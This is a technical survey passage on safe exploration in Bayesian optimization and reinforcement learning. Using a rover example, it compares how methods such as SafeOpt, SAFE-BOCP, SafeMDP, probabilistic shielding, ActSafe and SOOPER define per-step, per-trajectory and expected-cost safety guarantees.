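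Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, require each trial to be safe with at least a chosen probability, which sounds like a chance constraint. But they model g as one draw from a Gaussian process, so the probability describes what the learner knows about g. For a requirement of 90%, their rule accepts a setting when

μ(x) − 1.28 σ(x) ≥ 0,

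where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation. A limit of 10% on harm from normally distributed outcomes has almost the same form:

g(x) − 1.28 ρ(x) ≥ 0,

where ρ(x) is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The difference appears as data accumulate. σ(x) shrinks towards zero, so any setting with a positive g eventually passes Wei and colleagues' test. ρ(x) does not shrink. In the rover example, 0.5 − 1.28 × 0.4 is about −0.01, so the speed fails the 10% limit permanently.

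Banks call this quantity value-at-risk. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) describes it as a level that a random outcome falls below with probability at most α. The paper's method searches for the setting with the highest value-at-risk. Requiring value-at-risk to be at least zero would instead give a chance constraint on each trial.

For an allowed risk of 1%, the rover's average margin would have to be at least 2.33 × 0.4 = 0.93. This assumes the operators know the standard deviation. If they estimate it as 0.4 from ten drives, they can be 95% confident only that it is below 0.66, which raises the required average to 1.53. They must also know the shape of the distribution, because with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability that the margin falls below zero can be as high as 39%.

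### Risk-averse safe optimization

König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, model noise whose size varies with the setting. Their algorithm, RAGoOSE, solves the problem

minimize f(x) + w ρ²(x) subject to g(x) ≥ 0.

Here f(x) is the average cost of setting x, ρ²(x) is the variance of that cost, and w measures how much the user dislikes variance. (The paper writes w as α, but it is not an allowed risk.) The function g(x) is the amount by which a safety measurement, such as vibration, stays under its limit.

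The learner runs each setting several times, ten in the experiments. It treats the average cost as a measurement of f and the sample variance as a measurement of ρ², and fits separate Gaussian processes to f, ρ² and g. It then finds the setting with the lowest optimistic estimate of f + wρ² among those it has certified as safe and those that might be safe. If that setting is not yet certified, the learner tests a certified setting that could help to certify it.

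RAGoOSE penalizes variation only in the cost. König and colleagues assume constant noise in the safety measurement and leave modeling its variance to future work. As in SafeOpt, the randomness is therefore in the readings, and the safety constraint limits g(x) rather than the outcome of each run. A controller with low average vibration could still exceed the limit on some runs.

The first test of RAGoOSE used an artificial problem with three equally good optima: one unsafe, one safe but noisy, and one safe and quiet. It compared RAGoOSE with GoOSE, the safe algorithm it builds on, and with constrained Bayesian optimization, which permits violations during the search. Over 30 repetitions, RAGoOSE ended at settings with an average cost variance of 0.011, against 0.018 for GoOSE and 0.016 for the constrained method. The violation rates were 0.03%, 0.07% and 7.90%, respectively. The difference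 between the first two is a handful of violations in several thousand rounds, too few to show that RAGoOSE is safer than GoOSE. Each violation was a noisy reading that crossed the limit. This is the right count if the noise is part of the outcome, but if it is sensor error, some of the violations were false alarms.

On a positioning machine of a type used in semiconductor manufacturing, the team observed no violations. With w = 100, RAGoOSE reduced the average tracking error to 2.54 nanometres, compared with 4.99 for the machine's built-in tuner, but had a higher variance (0.0083 against 0.0058 square nanometres). With w = 0, the error was 2.46 and the variance 0.0092, so aversion to variance made little difference on this machine. Estimating the variance required ten times as many evaluations.

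### A limit on the number of violations

In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) give up the goal of zero violations to drop the norm bound. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, limits the fraction of unsafe trials in a run to a rate r that the user chooses. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong.

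In the version for noise-free readings, each trial immediately reveals whether it was unsafe, and the learner keeps a counter c. An unsafe trial raises c by η(1−a) and a safe one lowers it by ηa, where η is a step size and a is an internal target slightly below r. The counter determines the multiplier β in the learner's intervals. If c is zero or less, β is 0 and the learner accepts any setting whose estimated g is at least zero. As c approaches 1, β grows without limit. If c is 1 or more, the learner accepts only the safe seed.

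For example, with 50 trials, r = 0.3, η = 2 and a counter that starts at zero, a is 0.276. If the first trial is unsafe, c rises to 1.45 and the learner must return to the seed. One safe trial lowers c to 0.90, which gives β = 1.6. A second lowers β to 0.45, and a third returns it to zero. The learner becomes less cautious until another trial is unsafe, so it tends to use up its allowance.

The proof is a matter of counting. An unsafe trial can occur only while c is below 1, so c never exceeds 1 + η(1−a). But c also equals its starting value plus η times the difference between the number of unsafe trials and aT, where T is the length of the run. The number of unsafe trials therefore has a ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues choose a to make that ceiling equal rT:

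a = ( rT − 1 − (1−c₁)/η ) / (T−1),

where c₁ is the starting value of c. The argument makes no assumption about g beyond a safe seed. Nothing in the guarantee is random, and it needs no δ. The paper states the theorem for every positive rate, but the proof requires a to be positive. With η = 2 and c₁ = 0, this means that rT must exceed 1.5, so a limit of 1% needs a run of more than 150 trials.

The guarantee also does not limit the risk of any particular trial. In 100 trials with r = 0.1, the learner may make ten drives at speeds that are certain to wreck the rover. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for film recommendations, one of the paper's test cases, where an unsafe choice is a film the user rates below 4 out of 5.

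#### When the readings are noisy

With noisy readings, the learner can no longer be sure which trials were unsafe. The guarantee becomes

Pr[ fraction of unsafe trials ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the measurement noise. To obtain it, the learner counts a trial as unsafe whenever the reading falls below a positive margin. The margin depends on how often large errors occur, so the user must know a bound on that or estimate one from samples of the noise. For normal noise, 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the margin is 2.6 standard deviations. If all the rover's noise were sensor error, the margin would be 1.05, and the learner would count 92% of drives at the harmless speed with g(x) = 0.5 as unsafe.

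#### Comparison with SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial functions, with the correct kernel and with one whose length scale was three times too long. "Performance" below is the objective value reached, as a percentage of the best safe value.

| Test | Rate r | SafeOpt | SAFE-BOCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct kernel and valid norm bound, no noise, 20 trials | 10% | No violations, performance about 83% | Within r, performance 84.5% |
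| Wrong kernel, no noise, 20 trials | 10% | Above r, with higher performance than SAFE-BOCP | Within r, performance about 87.5% |
| Wrong kernel, no noise, 50 trials | 30% | Above r for much of the run, performance 94.5% by trial 25 | Within r throughout, performance 97.5% by trial 20 |
| Correct kernel, noisy, 25 trials, δ = 0.1 | 10% | Meets its target of no violations at the required confidence | Meets r at the required confidence |
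| Wrong kernel, noisy, 25 trials, δ = 0.1 | 10% | Meets its target only if the noise variance is at least 0.1 | Meets r at every noise level tested |

In the last test, more noise made SafeOpt safer because it widened the intervals. The first row is the fairest comparison for a user who trusts the kernel and the norm bound. In that row, SafeOpt had no violations, and SAFE-BOCP gained only about 1.5 percentage points from being allowed some. SAFE-BOCP is more useful when the user does not trust those assumptions and can tolerate a few failures.

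#### Counting outcomes instead of settings

In all these tests, a trial is unsafe only if g(x) itself is negative. If the rover drives at a speed where g(x) = 0.5, the drive never counts as unsafe, even if dust makes one drive in ten end in a slip. The learner could count slips as violations instead, because the proof for noise-free readings requires only that it sees every violation and has a fallback that never causes one. But when outcomes are random, even the safest known speed may occasionally cause a slip, so the learner may not have such a fallback.

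Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, avoid this problem by defining safety relative to a baseline. In their example, doctors treat patients one after another with a new blood-pressure drug, and a violation occurs when a patient does worse than under standard care by more than a set tolerance. Whether a violation occurs therefore depends on each patient's own outcome, including the part due to chance. Nobody observes how the same patient would have done under standard care, so the learner computes an upper bound on that outcome from earlier patients' records. The bound can be too low with probability ε, so the method aims for a lower violation rate to allow for such errors. The earlier patients must also resemble the new ones, or the method needs weights that correct for differences such as an older population at a second hospital.

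Standard care is the fallback and counts as safe by definition, even for a patient who does badly under it. The guarantee therefore limits how often the new treatment is worse than the old one, but not the total number of patients harmed.

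## What changes when actions have random consequences?

In a drug trial, one patient's reaction does not affect the next patient, but a rover that slips has to start its next action from wherever it ends up. The learner therefore has to keep a whole trajectory safe. It can fail by entering a safe place with no safe exit, or by taking many small risks that add up over a run.

### SafeMDP and the way back

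*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to environments with states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, uses a Gaussian process to model an unknown safety function g over the states. It certifies new states by SafeOpt's rule, using the lower bounds on g at states the rover may already enter.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that taking action a in state s always leads to the state f(s, a), and that the learner knows f. They acknowledge that this is not true of Markov decision processes in general. In their setting, g is the only uncertain part of the environment, so the only probability in their guarantee is δ.

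SafeOpt can try any certified setting at any time, but a rover cannot jump to a certified spot on the far side of a canyon. SafeMDP lets the rover enter a new state only if the state has three properties:

- **Safe:** the learner's bounds certify that g(s) ≥ 0.
- **Reachable:** one action leads to it from a state that the rover may already enter.
- **Returnable:** some sequence of actions leads from it back to the states that the rover could already enter, passing only through certified states.

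To find the returnable states, the algorithm starts with the old set of permitted states and adds every certified state that has an action leading into that set. It repeats this step with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. The third property matters in a crater, for example, where the rover can drive down the slope without damage and stand safely on the floor, but the climb out is too steep. SafeMDP keeps the rover out because the floor is safe and reachable but not returnable.

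In each round, SafeMDP picks the most uncertain expander, in SafeOpt's sense, among the permitted states. The rover drives there along the shortest path of certified states and takes a measurement. With probability at least 1−δ, every state on every trajectory is safe, and the rover eventually explores everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The rover is certain to be able to return home as long as the bounds are correct, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel had required only a minimum probability of return.

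The team tested SafeMDP in simulation on real terrain data from Mars, in a 120-by-70-metre area with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. In 525 rounds, the simulated rover safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return requirement soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety threshold crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Every test used a constant β of 2, which the team chose to make each round safe rather than the whole run, so the experiment supports the return requirement more than the 1−δ guarantee.

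### Where the proof breaks

The safety proof has two parts. The first shows that every certified state is safe. It uses the same induction as SafeOpt and does not involve transitions. The second shows that the rover is always in a certified state. It relies on a lemma that a state is returnable exactly when some sequence of actions takes the rover along one fixed path of certified states to the old set. Because such a path always exists, the rover can follow it and never leaves the certified states.

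Suppose that each step along the ledge takes the rover to the next spot with probability 0.999 and over the edge with probability 0.001. The certificates are still correct, since every spot on the ledge bears the rover's weight. The learner also knows that the canyon floor is unsafe. But a sequence of actions no longer produces one fixed path, so the lemma fails and the rover is no longer guaranteed to stay in certified states.

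The definition of "returnable" fails at the same point, because it requires f(s, a) to lie in a set, and f(s, a) is no longer a single state. If at least one possible landing place must lie in the set, every spot on the ledge qualifies, and SafeMDP sends the rover across with no limit on how often it falls. If every possible landing place must lie in the set, the theorem remains true, but no spot on the ledge qualifies and the rover never sets out. Some methods do rule out risky transitions altogether. To cross the ledge, a learner needs to know the probability of a fall at any point in the crossing.

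### The violation probability of a run

That likelihood is the violation probability q_P(π). If the kernel P is known, calculating backwards from the end of the run gives this probability exactly.

Let v_k(s) be the probability that a rover in state s is already in violation or will be at some point in its next k moves. With no moves left, only the present state matters:

v_0(s) = 1 if g(s) < 0, and 0 otherwise.

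With k moves left, a rover in an unsafe state has already broken the condition, so v_k(s) is again 1. Otherwise, policy π takes some action a, and the rover lands in state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). What happens after that depends only on s′, because the kernel takes no account of earlier states. The probability of a violation in the remaining k−1 moves is therefore v_{k−1}(s′), and averaging over the possible landing places gives

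v_k(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · v_{k−1}(s′).

For a run of H moves from the starting state s₀, the violation probability is q_P(π) = v_H(s₀). If the policy chooses its actions at random, the average also includes the randomness in those actions.

On the ledge, the sum has two terms. The rover falls with probability 0.001, after which a violation is certain, or it moves on and has one step fewer to go:

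v_k = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × v_{k−1}

This gives 0.001 for one step, 0.001999 for two, about 0.00996 for ten, and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, for a ledge of 50 steps. The operators know every fact about this ledge, including which spots are safe and how often the rover slips, so δ is zero. The rover still falls on about one crossing in 20. Over 20 crossings, the probability of at least one fall is 63%.

More data would not lower the risk, but a different policy might. If the rover slips with probability 0.0002 per step when it drives slowly, the risk of slipping during a crossing drops to just under 1%.

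If a designer kept SafeMDP for random moves and built the chance of a slip into the safety function, as in the drug trial, this would limit the risk at each state but not over a whole path. Suppose g(s) is 0.001 minus the probability of slipping at s. Every spot on the ledge then counts as safe again, but a path of 50 such states carries a 4.9% risk of a slip, and a path of 1,000 carries a 63% risk.

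### Per step, per trajectory and on average

Papers on safe exploration make three kinds of promise about chance. A per-step promise limits the probability of harm at each step, a per-trajectory promise limits q_P(π), and an expected-cost promise limits the average total cost of a run. On the ledge, the three give very different numbers:

| Promise | Quantity it limits | Value on the ledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
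| Per step | Probability of slipping off on one step | 0.1% |
| Per trajectory | Probability of a fall during the crossing | 4.9% |
| Expected cost, if a fall costs 1 | Average cost of a crossing | 0.049 |
| Expected cost, if every step spent on the canyon floor costs 1 | Average cost of a crossing | 1.25 |

The last two rows describe the same rover. A rover that falls early in the crossing can spend up to 50 steps on the canyon floor, so the second way of assigning costs gives an average about 26 times as high. A budget therefore means little unless the paper also defines its costs.

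Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, guarantee that at each step the state is within its safety limits with at least a chosen probability η. They study systems with random disturbances, such as an inverted pendulum. The guarantee needs no δ because the mean and variance of the disturbance are known, as are limits on the error of an approximate model of the system. The controller explores when the predicted next state leaves enough room for the disturbance, and otherwise applies a cautious input. If the system crosses a limit, a third type of input brings it back. This works for a pendulum, but not when crossing a limit is irreversible, as it is for a rover that falls to the bottom of a canyon.

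#### From steps to trajectories: Boole's inequality

Okawa and colleagues point out that a per-step promise also yields a probability for a sequence of steps. The simplest tool for this is Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the probability of harm is at most ε at each of H steps, then

q_P(π) ≤ H × ε.

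On the ledge, this gives 50 × 0.001 = 5%, close to the exact 4.9%. The inequality does not require the steps to be independent, which is useful because a gust of wind or a patch of ice often affects several steps in a row.

The bound can also be very loose. Suppose the probability of being outside the limits is exactly 1% at each of 50 steps. If all the violations happen in the same runs, for example because one run in a hundred takes place in a storm, the trajectory risk is 1%. If the steps are independent, it is 39%. If no run contains two violations, it is 50%, which is Boole's bound. An engineer who knows nothing about the dependence and wants a trajectory risk of at most 1% has to require a 99.98% probability of staying within the limits at every step.

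The bound also depends on which events go into the sum. A fallen rover stays on the canyon floor, so the probability that the rover is there rises from 0.1% after the first step to 4.9% after the last. Adding up these 50 probabilities gives 1.25, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Adding up the probabilities of slipping off on each step counts every fall once and gives the 5%.

#### From average costs to trajectories: Markov's inequality

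The 1.25 is also the average number of steps spent on the canyon floor. This is no coincidence, since the average number of unsafe steps always equals the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. An expected-cost constraint can thus limit the trajectory risk too, through Markov's inequality. If the total cost C of a run is never negative and its average is at most d, then for any level c above zero

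Pr[ C ≥ c ] ≤ d / c.

If more than a fraction d/c of the runs cost at least c, those runs alone would push the average cost above d. When each unsafe step costs 1 and c = 1, this gives the implication that Mestres and colleagues point out, that a budget of α keeps q_P(π) at or below α.

If the budget is 1 or more, the inequality does not limit the probability of a violation. For example, a rover that scrapes a wheel once on every run meets a budget of one scrape. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* cites the possibility of violations in every trajectory as a reason to avoid cumulative constraints in applications such as driving.

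The same paper works out what it costs to go through averages. A policy has a violation probability of at most α if the average share of time it spends in safe states is at least

1 − α/(H+1),

where H+1 is the number of states in a run of H moves. For the ledge and α = 5%, the rover could spend at most 0.098% of its time in unsafe states. In fact it spends 2.5% there, because it never gets up after a fall. It fails the average test by a factor of 25, although its violation probability of 4.9% is within the limit. A learner that uses the average test would reject this crossing and might give up the reward on the other side. The paper proves that the loss in reward is at most about λα for long runs, where λ measures how quickly the best achievable reward would rise if the average test were relaxed. The loss is small when the safety requirement is easy to meet. A very small α does not guarantee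 a small loss, though, because λ itself depends on α.

### When the probabilities are known

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can enforce a trajectory limit directly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this with a shield, a program that restricts which actions the learner may choose. The learner knows the part of the environment that matters for safety, but not the rewards. The shield keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below α during and after training. The theorem has no δ because the shield estimates nothing from data.

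The shield first computes m(s), the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. This m is 1 in unsafe states and elsewhere satisfies

m(s) = min over actions a of Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

The equation resembles the one for v_k, with the safest action in place of the policy's own and no limit on the number of moves. The usual way to solve it is to start from zero in all safe states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k repetitions, this gives the lowest possible risk over the next k moves, which may be far below the risk over a longer run. On an endless ledge where the rover can only go forward, 50 repetitions would give 4.9%, but the true risk is 100%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use methods that also approach the answer from above, and the shield uses the upper bound.

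#### Spending a risk budget

The shield then limits risk through a safety level for each state, which is the highest probability of a violation that the learner may still incur from there. The level starts at α. Before each move, the learner assigns a level to every state it could reach next. The average of these levels, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current level. No state may receive a level below the upper bound on m, because no policy is guaranteed to stay within a lower level.

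For example, let α be 5%, and suppose the next move puts the rover on firm ground with probability 0.9 and on loose gravel with probability 0.1. From firm ground, the rover can finish without risk. From gravel, even the best policy falls with probability 0.2, so the level there must be at least 0.2. This contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the total risk and leaves 0.03 of the allowed 0.05. The level on firm ground can therefore be as high as 0.03/0.9 ≈ 0.033, which lets the learner take a faster route that carries some risk.

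The proof follows the backward recursion. An unsafe state always has level 1, so with no moves left, the violation probability in any state is at most its level. If this bound holds with k−1 moves left, it also holds with k, because a state's violation probability is the average of the violation probabilities of the possible next states, and the average of their levels is at most the current state's level. The starting level is α, so the violation probability from the start is at most α.

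A rover that lands on the gravel now has a 20% chance of falling, four times the allowed risk, but the guarantee still holds. The 5% limit is an average over everything that might happen from the start of the run. The risk can rise above 5% during the run, and an operator who sees the rover reach the gravel may well want to call off the mission.

#### Tests of the shield

The team tried the shield with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one grid world, the agent has to get past lava within 600 steps. Each move goes in a random wrong direction with probability 0.04, which makes the direct route too dangerous for the allowed risk of 1%, so the agent has to find a bridge. PPO settled on the direct route at once without the shield, but with the shield it learned more slowly, found the bridge and stayed within the limit throughout. The largest test was a version of the video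 game Pac-Man with over 100,000 states relevant to safety, runs of up to 1,000 steps and an allowed risk of 1%.

Two established algorithms for constrained learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also appeared to learn the safety constraint, but neither earned good rewards in every environment. The comparison favours the shield because it receives the transition probabilities in advance, while the others have to learn by trial. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and suggest a future version that improves a conservative estimate of the safety dynamics as it learns. That version would also need a confidence level if its estimate came from random data.

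### What "safe in all episodes" means

Most learners don't know the transition probabilities, so their guarantees contain both δ and a promise about chance. In three prominent theorems, that promise concerns average cost. They all have the form

Pr[ J(π_n) ≤ d for every round n ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where J(π) is the expected total cost of one run of policy π and d is the budget. This is the two-level guarantee with J in place of the violation probability, and the proof has the same form.

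In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues assume a finite environment and one policy that the learner knows is strictly within budget. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated cost and runs only policies whose average cost, including the margins, is within budget. At first, the margins are so large that it can only repeat the known policy.

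The margins shrink slowly. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, where runs last 50 steps, δ = 0.05, and a known policy has an average cost 1 below the budget, OptPess-LP with the paper's constants would repeat that policy for more than 100 billion runs before trying anything else. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but these margins are unusable on a robot.

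In continuous state spaces, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise. A Gaussian process represents the learner's uncertainty about the function, separately from the chance represented by the noise. The learner starts with policies known to be safe and adds others when their expected cost is within budget under every function it still considers possible. It explores with whichever permitted policy passes through the most uncertain states.

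*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, runs a more ambitious policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the run.

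| Method | How the paper describes the result | Quantity within budget, with probability at least 1−δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP | "Zero constraint violation" | Average total cost of a run |
| ActSafe | "Safe during all episodes" | Average total cost of a run |
| SOOPER | Satisfies the safety constraint in every episode | Average total cost of a run, with later costs discounted |

These descriptions are correct, because in each paper the constraint is a limit on the average. But a reader who thinks of a constraint as "no collisions" could easily misunderstand them. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. The theorem then permits about 500 collisions in 1,000 runs, even when all the learner's bounds are correct, whereas this reader would expect none, with 95% confidence. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a collision to 50% per run, and a policy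 that collides once in half of its runs reaches that limit.

Liu and colleagues also offer an algorithm for learners that have no safe policy to start from, but its guarantee is weaker. It bounds the total amount by which expected costs exceed the budget over all runs, and a run with a low expected cost can offset one with a high expected cost.

#### Counting the actual costs is not enough

SOOPER is the easiest of the three to misread, because a single run can go over budget even though SOOPER keeps a running total of its costs. To that total, it adds the expected cost of the rest of the run. Suppose the budget is 1 and the rover has accumulated a cost of 0.5. The next action, followed by the cautious policy, leads to a crash costing 4 with probability 10% and otherwise costs nothing. The expected further cost is 0.4, so the sum is 0.9 and SOOPER proceeds. One time in ten, the run ends with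 a total of 4.5. The theorem allows this because the proof by Wendl and colleagues bounds the expected accumulated cost.

Their experiments also measure averages, usually over 128 trajectories. SOOPER stayed within budget by this measure in all its simulated tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three obstacles, it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the constraint throughout. An average is the right way to check the theorem, but it can hide individual runs that went far over budget.

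In ActSafe's experiments, the learner incurred no safety cost in ten episodes on each of two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. This is better than the paper's theorem guarantees. A version that planned with its best estimate and ignored the uncertainty did incur costs. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and let the learner practice for 200,000 steps without counting safety. After that, the learner violated the constraint much less than the methods it was compared with, though the proof does not cover this version.

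#### Turning a budget into a trajectory limit

To get a trajectory guarantee from these theorems, a user can assign a cost of at least 1 to every unsafe step and set the budget to α. Markov's inequality then turns the theorem for OptPess-LP or ActSafe into a two-level guarantee. As the ledge example shows, the result may be far stricter than necessary.

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER also assume a Lipschitz constant for the cost, so the cost must change gradually with the state and cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the safety limit. The designer can instead let the cost climb to 1 just before the limit, but then some safe states have a nonzero cost.

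SOOPER's discounting weakens the conversion further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision on step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. A budget of d therefore limits the probability of a violation in the first 100 steps to 2.7 times d, and this factor grows for longer runs. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that hold with high probability over particular states to future work.

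## Can a learner rule out transition risk instead of bounding it?

A limit on average cost or on violation probability still allows accidents, even when all the learner's bounds are correct. A stricter strategy rules them out by allowing an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and the learner can keep choosing such actions from each of those states. This strategy considers only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

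*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes ruling out transition risk in terms of closed sets. A set of state-action pairs is closed if every state that its actions could lead to also has an action in the set. A learner that starts in a closed set and uses only the set's actions therefore never leaves it. If all the pairs in the set are also harmless, the violation probability is exactly zero for a run of any length.

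The learner must find a set that is closed and harmless under every environment in its confidence set. It then has a two-level guarantee with α = 0:

Pr[ q_P(π_n) = 0 for every round n ] ≥ 1 − δ

If each event in a sequence has probability zero, the probability that any of them occurs is also zero, even if the sequence is infinite. So if the confidence event holds, the probability that a trajectory ever fails is zero, which leaves 1−δ as the only probability in the guarantee.

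### Return and arrival

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applies the strategy to a rover that has a model of how it may skid but must learn which ground is safe. The discrete version of the method assumes finitely many states and a known transition kernel P, and uses a Gaussian process to bound the safety function. As in SafeMDP, the rover may enter a state only if the state is safe, reachable and returnable, but reachability and returnability now account for every possible outcome of an action.

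Let S be the states the rover may already enter and I the larger set of states that the bounds certify as safe. The return operator adds to S every state in I that has an action with

Pr[next state ∈ I] = 1 and Pr[next state ∈ S] > 0.

The action must keep the agent within the certified states and have some chance of returning it to S. The calculation repeats this step with the enlarged S until no more states can be added. It then discards every state in I that did not qualify and starts again from the original S, stopping when a full pass discards nothing.

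Suppose the bounds certify the base and positions A, B and C, but not D, and the rover has only these actions:

| Position | Action | Possible next positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Drive | A (90%), B (10%) |
| Base | Creep | A (50%), base (50%) |
| A | Reverse | Base (80%), A (20%) |
| B | Reverse | A (70%), C (30%) |
| C | Reverse | B (90%), D (10%) |

In the first pass, A qualifies because reversing from it can reach the base and cannot leave the certified positions. B then qualifies because reversing from it can reach A. C does not qualify because reversing from it may end at D. The second pass discards B because a slip there could leave the rover at C, so only the base and A remain.

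From A, the rover returns to the base with probability 1, although it may need several attempts. The probability of failing ten times in a row is about one in ten million. The same reasoning applies to any finite set that survives the return operator, provided the rover chooses each action after seeing where the last one left it.

The arrival operator then admits a returnable state only if the rover can enter it by an action whose outcomes are all returnable. Driving from the base fails this test because the rover could overshoot to B. Creeping passes, so the operator admits A. If the rover couldn't creep, A would stay off limits even though it is safe and returnable. The percentages in the table don't affect these decisions, which would be the same even if the chance of overshooting were one in a billion.

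The rover decides what to measure using the scheme of GoOSE, an algorithm that *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced for deterministic transitions. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states certified as safe and an optimistic set of states that might still turn out to be safe. The rover moves only within the pessimistic set and takes measurements there that could show whether promising states near its goal are safe. SafeMDP, by contrast, explores the whole safe region whether or not the task requires it.

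Shinde and colleagues define the operators but do not prove a safety theorem for the complete method. The argument about closed sets would prove safety if the learner used a proven value of β and checked every outcome before each move. In practice, they consider a fixed β sufficient. Their planner plans for the most likely outcome of each action and replans when it detects that the next move would leave the returnable set.

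They tested the discrete version on eight simulated maps with hazards such as craters. Each move went to the intended cell with probability 0.35 and to each of two diagonal neighbours with probability 0.325. The rover reached its goal without a violation in all 80 trials, while a version of GoOSE that checked only the intended next cell had violations in 65% of them. This noise suits the strategy well because, although it is frequent, each move has only three possible outcomes, all close together.

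### Noise without a limit

A normal distribution gives every region of the map a nonzero probability. If the nearest unsafe ground is ten standard deviations from the rover's intended landing place, the probability of reaching it in one move is less than 10⁻²³, but the condition Pr[next state ∈ I] = 1 still fails. A single uncertified patch on the map makes it fail for every action at every position. The rover then has no permitted moves, since even its safe seed isn't closed. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* that a failure probability of zero is infeasible when a model's outcomes are unbounded.

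The continuous version of Safe Stochastic Explorer assumes normally distributed transitions, so it cannot use the discrete conditions. It drops the return condition, which means that the rover can get stuck. For arrival, it predicts the safety value at the rover's random landing place, approximates this value by a normal distribution with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, and accepts the move if

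μ′ − β σ′ ≥ 0.

The paper measures danger instead of safety, so its signs are reversed. σ′ combines the learner's uncertainty about g with the scatter in where the rover lands, so the test limits transition risk without ruling it out. A variant of the method lowers β in steps, to a minimum of 1.45, when the rover finds no new targets. Under the normal approximation, a move that barely passed at β = 1.45 would have a 7.4% chance of ending on unsafe ground, even if the rover knew g exactly. Ten such independent moves would have a 53% chance of including at least one violation.

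The results reflect this difference between the versions:

| Test | Trials per method | Violations, GoOSE baseline | Violations, Safe Stochastic Explorer | Goals reached, baseline | Goals reached, Safe Stochastic Explorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete map | 80 | 65% | 0 | 35% | 100% |
| Continuous map | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| Continuous map, β lowered when stuck | 425 | 51.3% | 9.9% | 48.2% | 88.5% |
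| Pushing objects, smaller assumed noise | 55 | 50.9% | 3.6% | 36.4% | 81.8% |
| Pushing objects, larger assumed noise | 55 | 50.9% | 0 | 36.4% | 76.4% |

Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations on the continuous map mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process, but the test would also allow some. In the last two rows, a simulated robot arm has to push past objects without tipping any too far. The model's noise there represents the objects' unknown weights, which don't vary from push to push. Assuming more noise eliminated the two violations but reduced the number of successes by three.

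The simulator for the continuous map cut off the noise at three standard deviations in each direction. A designer who does the same in a model of a real rover gets a bounded set of outcomes and can use the probability-1 conditions again. But if the real noise is normal, 0.54% of moves land outside the assumed box, and the probability of at least one such landing over 200 moves is 66%. The rover may come to no harm there, but the guarantee no longer covers it. To keep that probability below 1% over 200 moves, the designer must cut the noise off at about 4.2 standard deviations, so the rover needs more safe ground around every landing place. The result is again a two-level guarantee with a positive α, here 1%.

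### Learning which outcomes are possible

Roderick and colleagues consider a learner that knows which actions cause immediate harm but not where actions lead. In their example, a tightrope walker who loses balance is unhurt at that moment, but no later action can prevent the fall. To avoid such situations, the learner has to discover which outcomes each action can have.

Data can prove that an outcome is possible but not that it is impossible, because a rare outcome may simply not have occurred yet. The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), therefore relies on a known minimum probability p_min. Every transition is assumed to have either probability zero or a probability of at least p_min. A possible outcome then stays unseen in n tries with probability at most

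(1 − p_min)ⁿ.

For p_min = 0.01, this falls below 5% after 299 tries.

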